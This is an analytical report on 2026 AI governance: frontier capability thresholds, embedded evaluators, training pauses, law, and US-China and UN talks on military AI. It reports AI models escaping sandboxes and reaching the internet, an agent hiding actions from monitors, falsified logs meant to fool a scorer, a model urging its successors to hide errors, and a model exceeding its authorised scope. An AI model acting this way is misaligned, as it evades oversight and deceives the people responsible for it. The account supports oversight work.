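On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It decided on 1 September that the model met the threshold. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but it might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore assembled 20 newer flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. While working on these, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In sessions led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

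OpenAI both produced this evidence and reached the verdict. Under its framework, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a safety committee of the board oversees the process. A 2025 agreement with Delaware's attorney general allows that committee to halt a release that management has approved. The federal government had no comparable power. A White House official said that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

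To justify the release, OpenAI had to show that its safeguards worked. It tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, and the model refused 91.5 per cent of the requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters had to catch the roughly one attempt in twelve that got past Astra. OpenAI also gave both models the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulated setting and planted tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol went for those targets in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. That is a large improvement, but *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by the testing organisation Apollo Research, notes that Apollo and OpenAI had already found that a model's awareness of being evaluated affects its behaviour. OpenAI began a limited release on 3 September and reserved the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers.

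A developer that has kept a model's weights to itself can withdraw the model by cutting off access. But the developer can still use the model internally, so a regulator worried about AI agents inside the company would need a separate power over internal use.

### The argument that a model is safe enough

When a model crosses a threshold, the developer has to respond. A safety case is the developer's argument that its response is sufficient. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and aircraft. They state the main claim, that the system is safe enough for a particular use, then the smaller claims that support it and the evidence for each, so that a reviewer can look for the weakest part of the argument.

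Apollo Research will test four claims of this kind at OpenAI, according to the company's announcement, which the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The claims are that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developer's control, that demanding tests do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. A clean record of internal use is reassuring only if the monitors would have noticed an attempt. The whole case therefore depends heavily on people being able to read the model's reasoning and trust it.

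Outside review can expose a weak argument, but it may come too late to affect a release. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic made an argument about the risk of catastrophe if Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automated research. Customers had been using Opus 4.6 since February when METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May. METR found that the report did not adequately support the argument and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

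### How far inside can an evaluator get?

An evaluator who can only query a released model has about as much access as a customer. She can show that the model does something dangerous, but failing to make it do so proves little, because she may not have found the right prompt or the developer's filters may be hiding the ability. She can estimate the model's capabilities better if she gets it before release and without the filters, and its raw chains of thought may help her work out why it acted as it did. To learn whether training rewarded the behaviour, she needs checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training), the training records, and access to the staff who made the choices. An evaluator embedded in the company might also find problems she would not have known to ask about.

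In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to slow the pace of model advances. He proposed three steps: embedded evaluators inside the companies, coordination between companies on pace, and cooperation between states. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The same day, Altman also promised embedded evaluators at OpenAI and said they would get "employee-like access".

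The details took longer to agree on. Both companies had sought considerable control over what the outsiders could publish, according to a Reuters report carried in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

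OpenAI followed a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* summarised Apollo's. The agreements differ considerably.

| Evaluator | What it can examine | Main limits | What it may publish |
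|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people see internal systems roughly as the company's own risk teams do | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Its findings, without a veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | A narrow assignment | Only what Anthropic approves |
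| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people see selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records for four months | Agreed claims, models and periods; only staff whom OpenAI authorises | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and many transcripts, for six weeks from early December | OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access | Its own report, subject to redactions and without results on internal-only models |

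METR will also examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and can set its own priorities within it. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly serve OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Altman has not yet delivered what he promised. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. An employee who thinks management is wrong about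 a risk would therefore have to say so with management's knowledge.

OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. It also says the programme supports its commitments under the White House Accord, which is plausible because the Accord requires only an external auditor or evaluator. More worryingly, OpenAI fired three safety employees in October. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, while the company said all three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Outsiders can't settle that dispute, but whatever access the contract allows, an evaluator learns less from staff who are afraid to talk.

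The rule against publishing results on internal-only models may do the most damage. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of an internal-only model. Transluce could study such a model and report everything to the board's safety committee, but it could not tell the public what it found.

Financial ties are another weakness of embedded evaluation. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will directly fund the work of its first embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than five billion dollars. Transluce, by contrast, takes no payment from OpenAI apart from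 computing costs and workspace.

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for the state, and a bank can't choose or dismiss them, whereas the evaluators depend on a company's invitation. The evaluators have won rights to inspect and publish, and METR's right to contest redactions in public is valuable, but the companies still decide whether to stop development.

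### Can a company stop in practice?

Between July and October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed parts of their work several times.

| Case | Trigger | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | The Hugging Face attack and signs that Astra might be Critical | RL training of its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, largest RL run | The same concerns | One planned run for future versions of Astra | Until 28 August |
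| Anthropic, summer | Came after break-ins by Claude models during cyber tests | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks for the RL environments |
| OpenAI, September | A research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access | RL training and internal use of frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | A public release planned for October | No end date announced |

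In each case the developer made the decision itself, so stopping is possible in practice, at least for a company that wants to stop and expects to restart soon. OpenAI stopped at what it called "great cost", with a competitive product close to release. Axios suggested that the August delay might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cybersecurity concerns.

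OpenAI paused only its largest training runs and continued smaller-scale training and evaluation, Fortune (2026) reported. The company announced the two-week pause on 18 August, after it had ended, so nobody outside could have checked at the time whether those runs had stopped. There is even less public information about GPT-6.1 Astra. It comes from a Wall Street Journal report of 28 September, and no published test results show how far the model fell short.

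OpenAI also had to decide when it was safe to resume, and the September incident shows how difficult that was. After spending weeks hardening its research systems, the company judged that the new requirements were in place and restarted the large run on 28 August. About three weeks later, a different model escaped. Before resuming on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its defences. The agents escaped from their isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and reported that it had found no path to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

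In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research found another weakness, which agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Under a stricter arrangement, training could not resume until outside reviewers had verified the repairs. That would have lengthened the September pause, perhaps by weeks, and given OpenAI's competitors that much more time.

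Nobody has yet tested whether a company can sustain a long pause. Pausing for eleven days sets a developer back less than pausing for a year, and a developer that expects its rivals to continue will feel more pressure to resume with every month. This is roughly why Anthropic dropped its earlier pledge to pause.

### When AI does the research

A decision to pause also assumes that people are directing the research, and they are doing less of it than before. In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models had gone in four years from barely producing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The company counts work as led by Claude at a level it calls AL4, at which humans still supervise.

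Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figure needs an outside check. It also measures a share of the work, not how much faster the research goes. If the shares measure working time, and Claude did its 26 per cent instantly while everything else took as long as before, research would speed up by only about 35 per cent. A larger effect would have to come from AI's help with the work that people still lead, or from experiments nobody would otherwise have run.

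Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's team at Anthropic estimated that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Within that range, a year's progress at the old rate takes about four to nine months. The team estimated that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

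Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is a real concern. But METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and an outside expert might have read it differently. METR's tests of public models provide some separate support. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded that the skills useful for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

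Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR compared the policy with her colleagues' report and wrote that Anthropic seems to have already crossed that threshold. But the policy is voluntary, so Anthropic officially decides whether it has.

The concern behind that threshold is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over more and more of the research that produces more capable AI systems. A person may still choose the research question, approve the computing budget and decide whether to train the next model. But if Claude designs an experiment, runs it and writes the summary, most of that person's evidence comes from the system they are supposed to control. This puts them in much the same position as METR's investigators with their AI reviewers.

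There is some evidence that a model might try to influence its successors. According to UA.News, OpenAI has published findings that GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, began leaving instructions advising future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. If a company lets models prepare training data or design tests for the next generation, such instructions could reach that generation more directly. OpenAI also expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models, so the same concern will apply to its safeguards.

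However much of its research a company automates, it could keep certain decisions for people, such as starting a large run or changing the monitors. It could also plant errors in AI-led work and count how many its supervisors notice. Outsiders would learn more about human control from that count than from the 26 per cent figure, because two companies with the same share of AI-led research could differ greatly in how well they supervise it.

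### What the law already requires

The EU has the strongest powers over frontier models. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as posing systemic risk unless the developer can show otherwise. Since August 2025, developers of new models in this category have had to test them (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, examine a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

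A voluntary code of practice sets out how developers can comply with the Act. Before release, companies that sign its safety chapter give the Commission a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable, which is close to a safety case. They also bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, so it must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

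The main gap concerns models that stay inside a company. The Act's duties generally begin when a developer puts a model on the European market, so the Commission can block a dangerous product there but has much less power over a training run in Texas.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, imposes some of these requirements. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, release a report with each new frontier model, and regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Lawfare notes that startups dispute whether the revenue threshold, which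 New York also adopted, spares them the burden of compliance.

California's definition of a critical safety incident may not cover something like the Hugging Face attack. Loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, and the attack caused neither. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls can also count, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The falsified log entries that METR saw were meant to deceive the scorer rather than OpenAI, so OpenAI could have argued that it didn't have to report them.

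New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Decoder groups Illinois's SB 315 with these two laws as a transparency measure.

California's SB 53 lets each developer write its own framework and fines it up to a million dollars for breaking it. This makes a company's promises enforceable, which is an advance on voluntary commitments. But a developer can reduce its risk of a fine by promising less, and a million dollars is 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company in the law's main category. The law does not require developers to get approval before they train or release a model. California can also act more forcefully through the courts. In November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and described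 the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro.

Amodei's company had supported all three state measures, but in June he argued that transparency was no longer enough. He called for mandatory tests by qualified third parties covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other risks grow faster. Under his proposal, a federal agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground unsafe aircraft. A proposed AI Kill Switch Act, publicised by Representative Ted Lieu's office, is before Congress, but no federal agency yet has the general power Amodei described.

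### Does control require a slower pace?

Amodei and Altman both said in September that the industry needs to pace the frontier, and an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" took the same position. The case for a slower pace starts with the fact that some safety work takes calendar time. Apollo's pilot, for example, will last four months. If capabilities really are advancing twice as fast as before, those four months will bring as much progress as eight used to, and OpenAI may replace the models under study before the second report appears.

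Mark Zuckerberg suggested on 15 September that the industry did not need a general slowdown. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, which implies that each company can judge when to wait. Long before the essay, in June 2025, Jensen Huang said in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. He argued that safe development happens in the open, where others can examine it.

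All four men have commercial interests in the answer, which is a reason to examine the arguments themselves. Huang's company sells chips and would sell fewer of them in a slowdown. Anthropic and OpenAI are among the leaders, and a slower race could help them stay there. The sceptics reasonably argue that a company that slows down alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. Some safeguards also improve with money and computing power instead of time. OpenAI extended its monitoring within weeks because it was willing to pay for it. If AI speeds up safety research as much as everything else, a general slowdown would delay the safeguards too.

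This last argument assumes that people can check safety research done by AI, but METR's experience with its AI reviewers is not encouraging. Huang's point about openness is stronger as a criticism of secrecy than as a remedy. Outsiders could study published weights much more thoroughly than Transluce can study OpenAI's models in six weeks, but if they found something alarming, nobody could recall the copies.

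The events of 2026 support a conditional slowdown more than a permanently lower speed. OpenAI restarted its large run when it considered its safeguards ready, and Zuckerberg's delay followed the same reasoning. He and Amodei therefore agree that a developer should sometimes wait, but disagree about whether its competitors should have to wait too. In June, Amodei had proposed that a public agency should be able to make competitors wait.

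## How is human control of military and nuclear decisions being agreed?

No public agency can make one country's armed forces wait for another's, so the United States and China have to agree between themselves if they want humans to keep control of military AI. Military AI is the only area in which both governments have stated a rule about human control. They stated one for nuclear weapons in November 2024, and two years later Trump's administration announced an understanding with Xi that covers military decisions in general.

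### From Lima to Shenzhen

In spring 2024 the US State Department publicly asked China and Russia to match a pledge by the United States, Britain and France that humans, never AI systems, would decide to use nuclear weapons. China did so on 16 November, when President Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in Lima and the two countries affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The UN General Assembly later quoted those words in *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). According to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, all five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, including Russia, have now affirmed the principle.

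The Lima affirmation covers only the final decision. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles in flight, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false. Petrov had no authority to launch anything. A government could therefore give his job to an AI system and still honour the affirmation, as long as a person decided how to respond to its report. The Assembly also quoted a wider policy from France and Britain, which promise human control "for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". Petrov's judgement would surely count as informing one.

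Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Pacific economies. The next day, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is the administration's term for AI). He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview he gave a third version: "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (Reuters in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

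China's state news agency, Xinhua, had published its own account on the day of the meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). In it, Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This is broader than Bessent's rule because it covers civilian AI and makes no exception for minor matters. It is also weaker, because Xinhua presents it as Xi's proposal rather than an agreement between the two men and doesn't mention armed forces in connection with AI.

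Xi's words were not new either. He had used the phrase "under human control" when urging AI safeguards at the White House in September, according to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), and his Global AI Governance Initiative contained the same idea in 2023. Someone who read only Xinhua would conclude that Xi had repeated a familiar position. Trump partly supports Bessent's account, since he told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*), but he did not list them.

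An official joint text would settle what Trump and Xi agreed, but neither Bessent nor Xinhua pointed to one. Bessent's words "when it says that both sides agree" might mean that he had a document in mind. Fakti.bg's *Trump and Xi agreed on human control over military AI* noted that Bessent left unclear whether the two sides had agreed any written mechanism or a schedule for further talks. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the leaders were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, which would give them an early opportunity to publish a joint text.

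### What Trump and Xi have not defined

*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the rule would work. A military action might be "major" because of the number of people it kills, the weapon, the target or the political consequences. Sinking one patrol boat in peacetime might kill ten people and start a war, while destroying a hundred trucks might be routine in a war that has already begun. Bessent's first version avoids this problem by covering every military decision. But ships defend themselves against salvos of missiles with systems that can fire faster than a sailor could approve each shot, and this version would forbid those systems if "involved" means approving each shot. Bessent probably didn't mean that, which suggests that either "involved" or "any" has to be read less strictly.

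Human involvement could mean choosing the target, approving a target the machine has chosen, watching with the power to cancel the attack, or ordering a campaign in which the machine later chooses targets itself. These arrangements give the human very different amounts of influence over who dies.

Decision-support systems analyse intelligence and recommend targets or plans but don't fire weapons. They formally make no decisions, though in practice they may determine which targets an officer considers. A government that wanted to exclude these systems from the rule could cite a humanitarian benefit. According to UNRIC's *A debate moves from fiction to reality*, they can help commanders weigh the expected harm to civilians while planning an attack. That benefit depends on commanders having time to use the information.

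Finally, neither Washington nor Beijing has said how it would find out whether the other was complying.

### A strike approved in eight seconds

Suppose an AI system uses drone footage and intercepted radio traffic to identify a building as an enemy missile headquarters, and recommends an air strike. An officer sees an aerial image, a confidence score of 92 per cent and an estimate that two civilians will die. She approves the strike after eight seconds, a rate that would allow 450 approvals an hour.

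With one setting changed, the strike goes ahead unless she cancels it within eight seconds. The results for both arrangements depend on which version of the understanding applies and how one reads it.

| Reading | She must approve | She can only cancel |
|---|---|---|
| Humans take part in every military decision | Passes | Passes if watching counts as taking part |
| AI is not autonomous in major actions | Passes | Fails if the strike is major; otherwise the rule doesn't apply |
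| A human launches every major operation | Passes | Passes if a commander ordered the wider operation |
| Human control means the power to refuse or stop | Passes | Passes only if she can react in time |
| Human control means an informed judgement | Probably fails | Probably fails |

The approved strike satisfies every reading except the last, although the officer has done little more than look at the screen. She can't check in eight seconds whether the intercepts are genuine or whether a school has reopened next door. If the system is wrong, she is in the position of the radiologists who followed a machine's mistaken suggestions, but with less time and no other evidence to consult. Her approval also wouldn't establish meaningful human control, because it doesn't show that anyone understands the system and can answer for it, though a commander elsewhere in the chain might.

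The laws of war are stricter in some respects than any of Bessent's versions. They already require parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. A lawyer could use them to challenge an eight-second approval if the officer had time to check more and didn't. But they don't specify how long she must think, and a government might argue that the checks took place earlier, when engineers tested the system and commanders set its limits.

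### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department deliberately chose "judgment" over "control". American officials have explained that an operator need not steer the weapon or approve each shot, and that humans can exercise judgment when they decide how, when, where and why to use it. The appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation.

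This standard allows a weapon that picks its own targets, which the second of Bessent's versions would forbid in a major action. But the directive also sets procedures, while neither government has described any for the Shenzhen understanding. Under the directive, developers must test the weapon in realistic conditions, and three senior officials must approve most fully autonomous designs before formal development and again before the weapon enters service. Certain defensive systems are exempt, including some operator-supervised ones that protect ships and bases from sudden attack. The deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

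The AI system behind the eight-second strike might not undergo those reviews. If it only recommends targets and a human then orders an ordinary aircraft to attack, the department could treat the software as a planning tool rather than part of a weapon.

The directive is also departmental policy, so a later secretary can rewrite it without Congress's approval. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June 2026 to preserve human accountability and judgement as the armed forces adopt AI, but Congress has not passed them. Frudd reported that in September the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones.

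In a 2022 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, China's government listed five features of an "unacceptable" weapon, including that no human takes part at any point in its task, that nobody can stop it once it has started, and that it can learn to exceed what its makers expected. If Beijing meant that a weapon is unacceptable only when it has all five features, few real systems would qualify, since an army would have little reason to buy a weapon it couldn't switch off. Both versions of the eight-second strike would then be permissible. So American and Chinese officials could each endorse "human control" while referring to standards that neither would find very demanding.

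### The Geneva talks

Diplomats in Geneva were in the last hours of a conference on autonomous weapons when Bessent described the understanding on CNBC. They were meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. For more than a decade, governments have discussed adding a protocol on lethal autonomous weapons.

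Once a person activates a weapon of this kind, it selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the operator may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. A drone that a pilot flies and fires remotely therefore doesn't count, and neither does the system whose recommendation the officer approved in eight seconds. The version that lets her cancel might count, depending on how states define intervention.

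The parties to the convention decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Russia, the United States and Israel were the main opponents of a binding instrument at the conference, according to ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026). The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, told reporters that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" and that the parties settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. On 21 November, the 128 participating states gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

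The experts had already agreed on elements that an instrument could contain, without saying what legal force it should have. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or target people directly, and to restrict the others. Thöni said the new talks would similarly divide weapons into those that states can prohibit and those they can regulate.

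António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. His disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, nevertheless called the mandate a "significant achievement" and stressed that a treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Campaigners disagreed. Before the conference, Verity Coyle had accused some states of "weaponizing" the consensus rule against progress, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Her organisation had asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol within one year.

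A month earlier, 163 states in the General Assembly's disarmament committee had backed a resolution calling for negotiations. The Assembly votes by majority, so the three opponents in Geneva could not block it. But General Assembly resolutions are not binding, and a convention protocol binds only the states that accept it. The United States could let others write a protocol and then refuse to join, so its opposition makes more sense if it expects a protocol to make such weapons less acceptable even for states that don't join.

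Supporters could also negotiate a treaty outside the convention. Campaigners against anti-personnel mines did this and got a ban in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it, and several members have recently moved to leave. A treaty on autonomous weapons without those three countries would leave out some of the armed forces most likely to build them. This is the best argument for the consensus rule, but it weakens each time these countries use the rule to postpone a decision.

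China's position is less clear. It abstained when the UN General Assembly voted on autonomous weapons in December 2025, while 164 states voted in favour and six voted against, including the United States, Russia and Israel.

### The resolution on nuclear command

On 1 December 2025, the same day as that vote, the Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, its first on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. These systems detect an attack, help leaders plan a response and carry their orders to the forces. The Assembly "demands" that humans keep control and oversight of these systems, including those that contain AI. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies on how they will ensure this, and to state that their systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also asks them to tell other states voluntarily how they put these policies into practice,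 as far as national security allows.

The resolution goes well beyond the Lima affirmation. It would cover an AI system in Petrov's job, and perhaps one that only relayed messages. The vote was 118 in favour and nine against, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, which have no nuclear weapons. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

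Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, have set out the reasons some of these governments gave:

- Russia considered it premature for the Assembly to take up the subject before the nuclear powers had discussed it among themselves.
- France, the United Kingdom and the United States objected that the text didn't reflect AI's potential benefits for nuclear command. China's reasoning was similar.
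- Pakistan said that the text left out other risks from combining AI with nuclear weapons, and overlooked how much states differ in managing their command systems and in what they disclose about them.

The Western objection has some basis, because the opportunities from AI that the Assembly acknowledges concern the verification of nuclear disarmament and not, for example, a better warning system that might catch a false alarm. But that would be a modest reason for France and Britain to vote against a principle they already say they support in broad terms. Mennesson and Harjani think the nuclear powers wanted to prevent even a non-binding resolution from creating expectations about their conduct. The request to publish policies and explain how they work would create such expectations.

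The US government had also become more hostile to UN texts on military AI in general. It voted for a resolution on the subject in 2024 but against a similar one in 2025, saying that the text risked leading to "a global governance regime" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). That explanation did not concern the nuclear resolution, but it fits the administration's preference for settling such matters directly with Beijing.

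The disagreement continued in 2026. In October, India, which had abstained, told the Assembly's disarmament committee that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026) reported that 75 states at an early December conference on the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for full human control over the arsenals, and that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting. The nuclear powers are therefore willing to say that a human decides, but much less willing to let other states define what that involves.

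### Why the rule is hard to verify, and why it may still help

Inspectors could count missiles and silos under older arms-control treaties, but human control is harder to verify because it depends on software and on what an officer does in a few seconds. A software update could allow a drone that once waited for approval to attack by itself, and satellite images wouldn't reveal the change. A log could record when the officer pressed the button but not whether she had thought about it, and the government that held the log could alter it. Even after an attack, public information often doesn't establish how far humans were involved, according to Anews.

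Nuclear command systems are even more difficult because governments keep them isolated and secret. A government that let a rival study how AI feeds into its warning system might show the rival how to deceive it. Technical checks on computing might detect a large training run, but they would not reveal what an army does with the finished model.

The promise has some value in the nuclear case, even though a government can break it undetected, because leaders have their own reasons to keep it. A president who lets software decide on a launch gives up the most important power of the office and risks having the country destroyed by a programming error. The main danger is that fear of a faster opponent will push leaders to automate more of the process. If Washington believes that Beijing will keep a human in charge, it has less reason to shorten its own deliberations, and the same is true for Beijing.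 Repeating the commitment and publishing procedures would strengthen that belief a little, even without inspectors. Mennesson and Harjani make the related point that the resolution gives later talks a common reference even though it binds nobody.

The incentive to give up human control is stronger in conventional war. A side that lets its drones fire without human approval may gain a few seconds on every shot, and its generals may think this worth the occasional mistake. A shared rule would help officers and legislators who wanted to keep human control, but it would not remove the speed advantage.

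The rule could also make an accident look deliberate. Suppose a Chinese drone malfunctions and fires on an American ship. If the American admiral believes that China's drones choose their own targets, she may suspect an error, but she may also fear that more attacks will follow before anyone in Beijing can stop them. If she trusts the rule and regards the attack as major, she will worry less about runaway machines but assume that someone ordered the attack. China would then have to convince her quickly that nobody did, perhaps through the AI-incident channel that the two governments announced in September.

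## How is international consensus sought, and who disagrees?

The incident channel needed only two governments to agree. Politicians who call for international consensus on AI usually mean wider agreement than that, though they don't all mean the same thing.

### Three meanings of consensus

In diplomacy, states adopt a decision by consensus when none of them formally opposes it and no vote is held. A government that dislikes the text can let it pass and explain its reservations afterwards. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 this way, creating the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The United States let the resolution pass, but voted against the appointment of the Panel's 40 members the following February. Only Paraguay joined it in voting against, while 117 states voted in favour.

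Scientists use "consensus" to mean agreement about evidence. They reach it when most specialists in a field, after trying to prove one another wrong, draw the same conclusion. There can be a consensus despite a few dissenters, and specialists can also agree about what nobody knows yet. But scientific agreement doesn't settle policy. Two people may agree that a model has a one per cent chance of causing a disaster and still disagree about whether to run the risk.

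Campaigners have lately used consensus in another sense, as permission, arguing that developers should not build a certain kind of AI until there is agreement that they can do it safely. At the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, one government can block a rule by objecting, and the armed forces carry on as before. If developers needed consensus before building, an objection would stop them instead. Choosing whether AI or its regulation should wait for international consensus therefore also means choosing whether development continues in the meantime.

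### Who would give permission?

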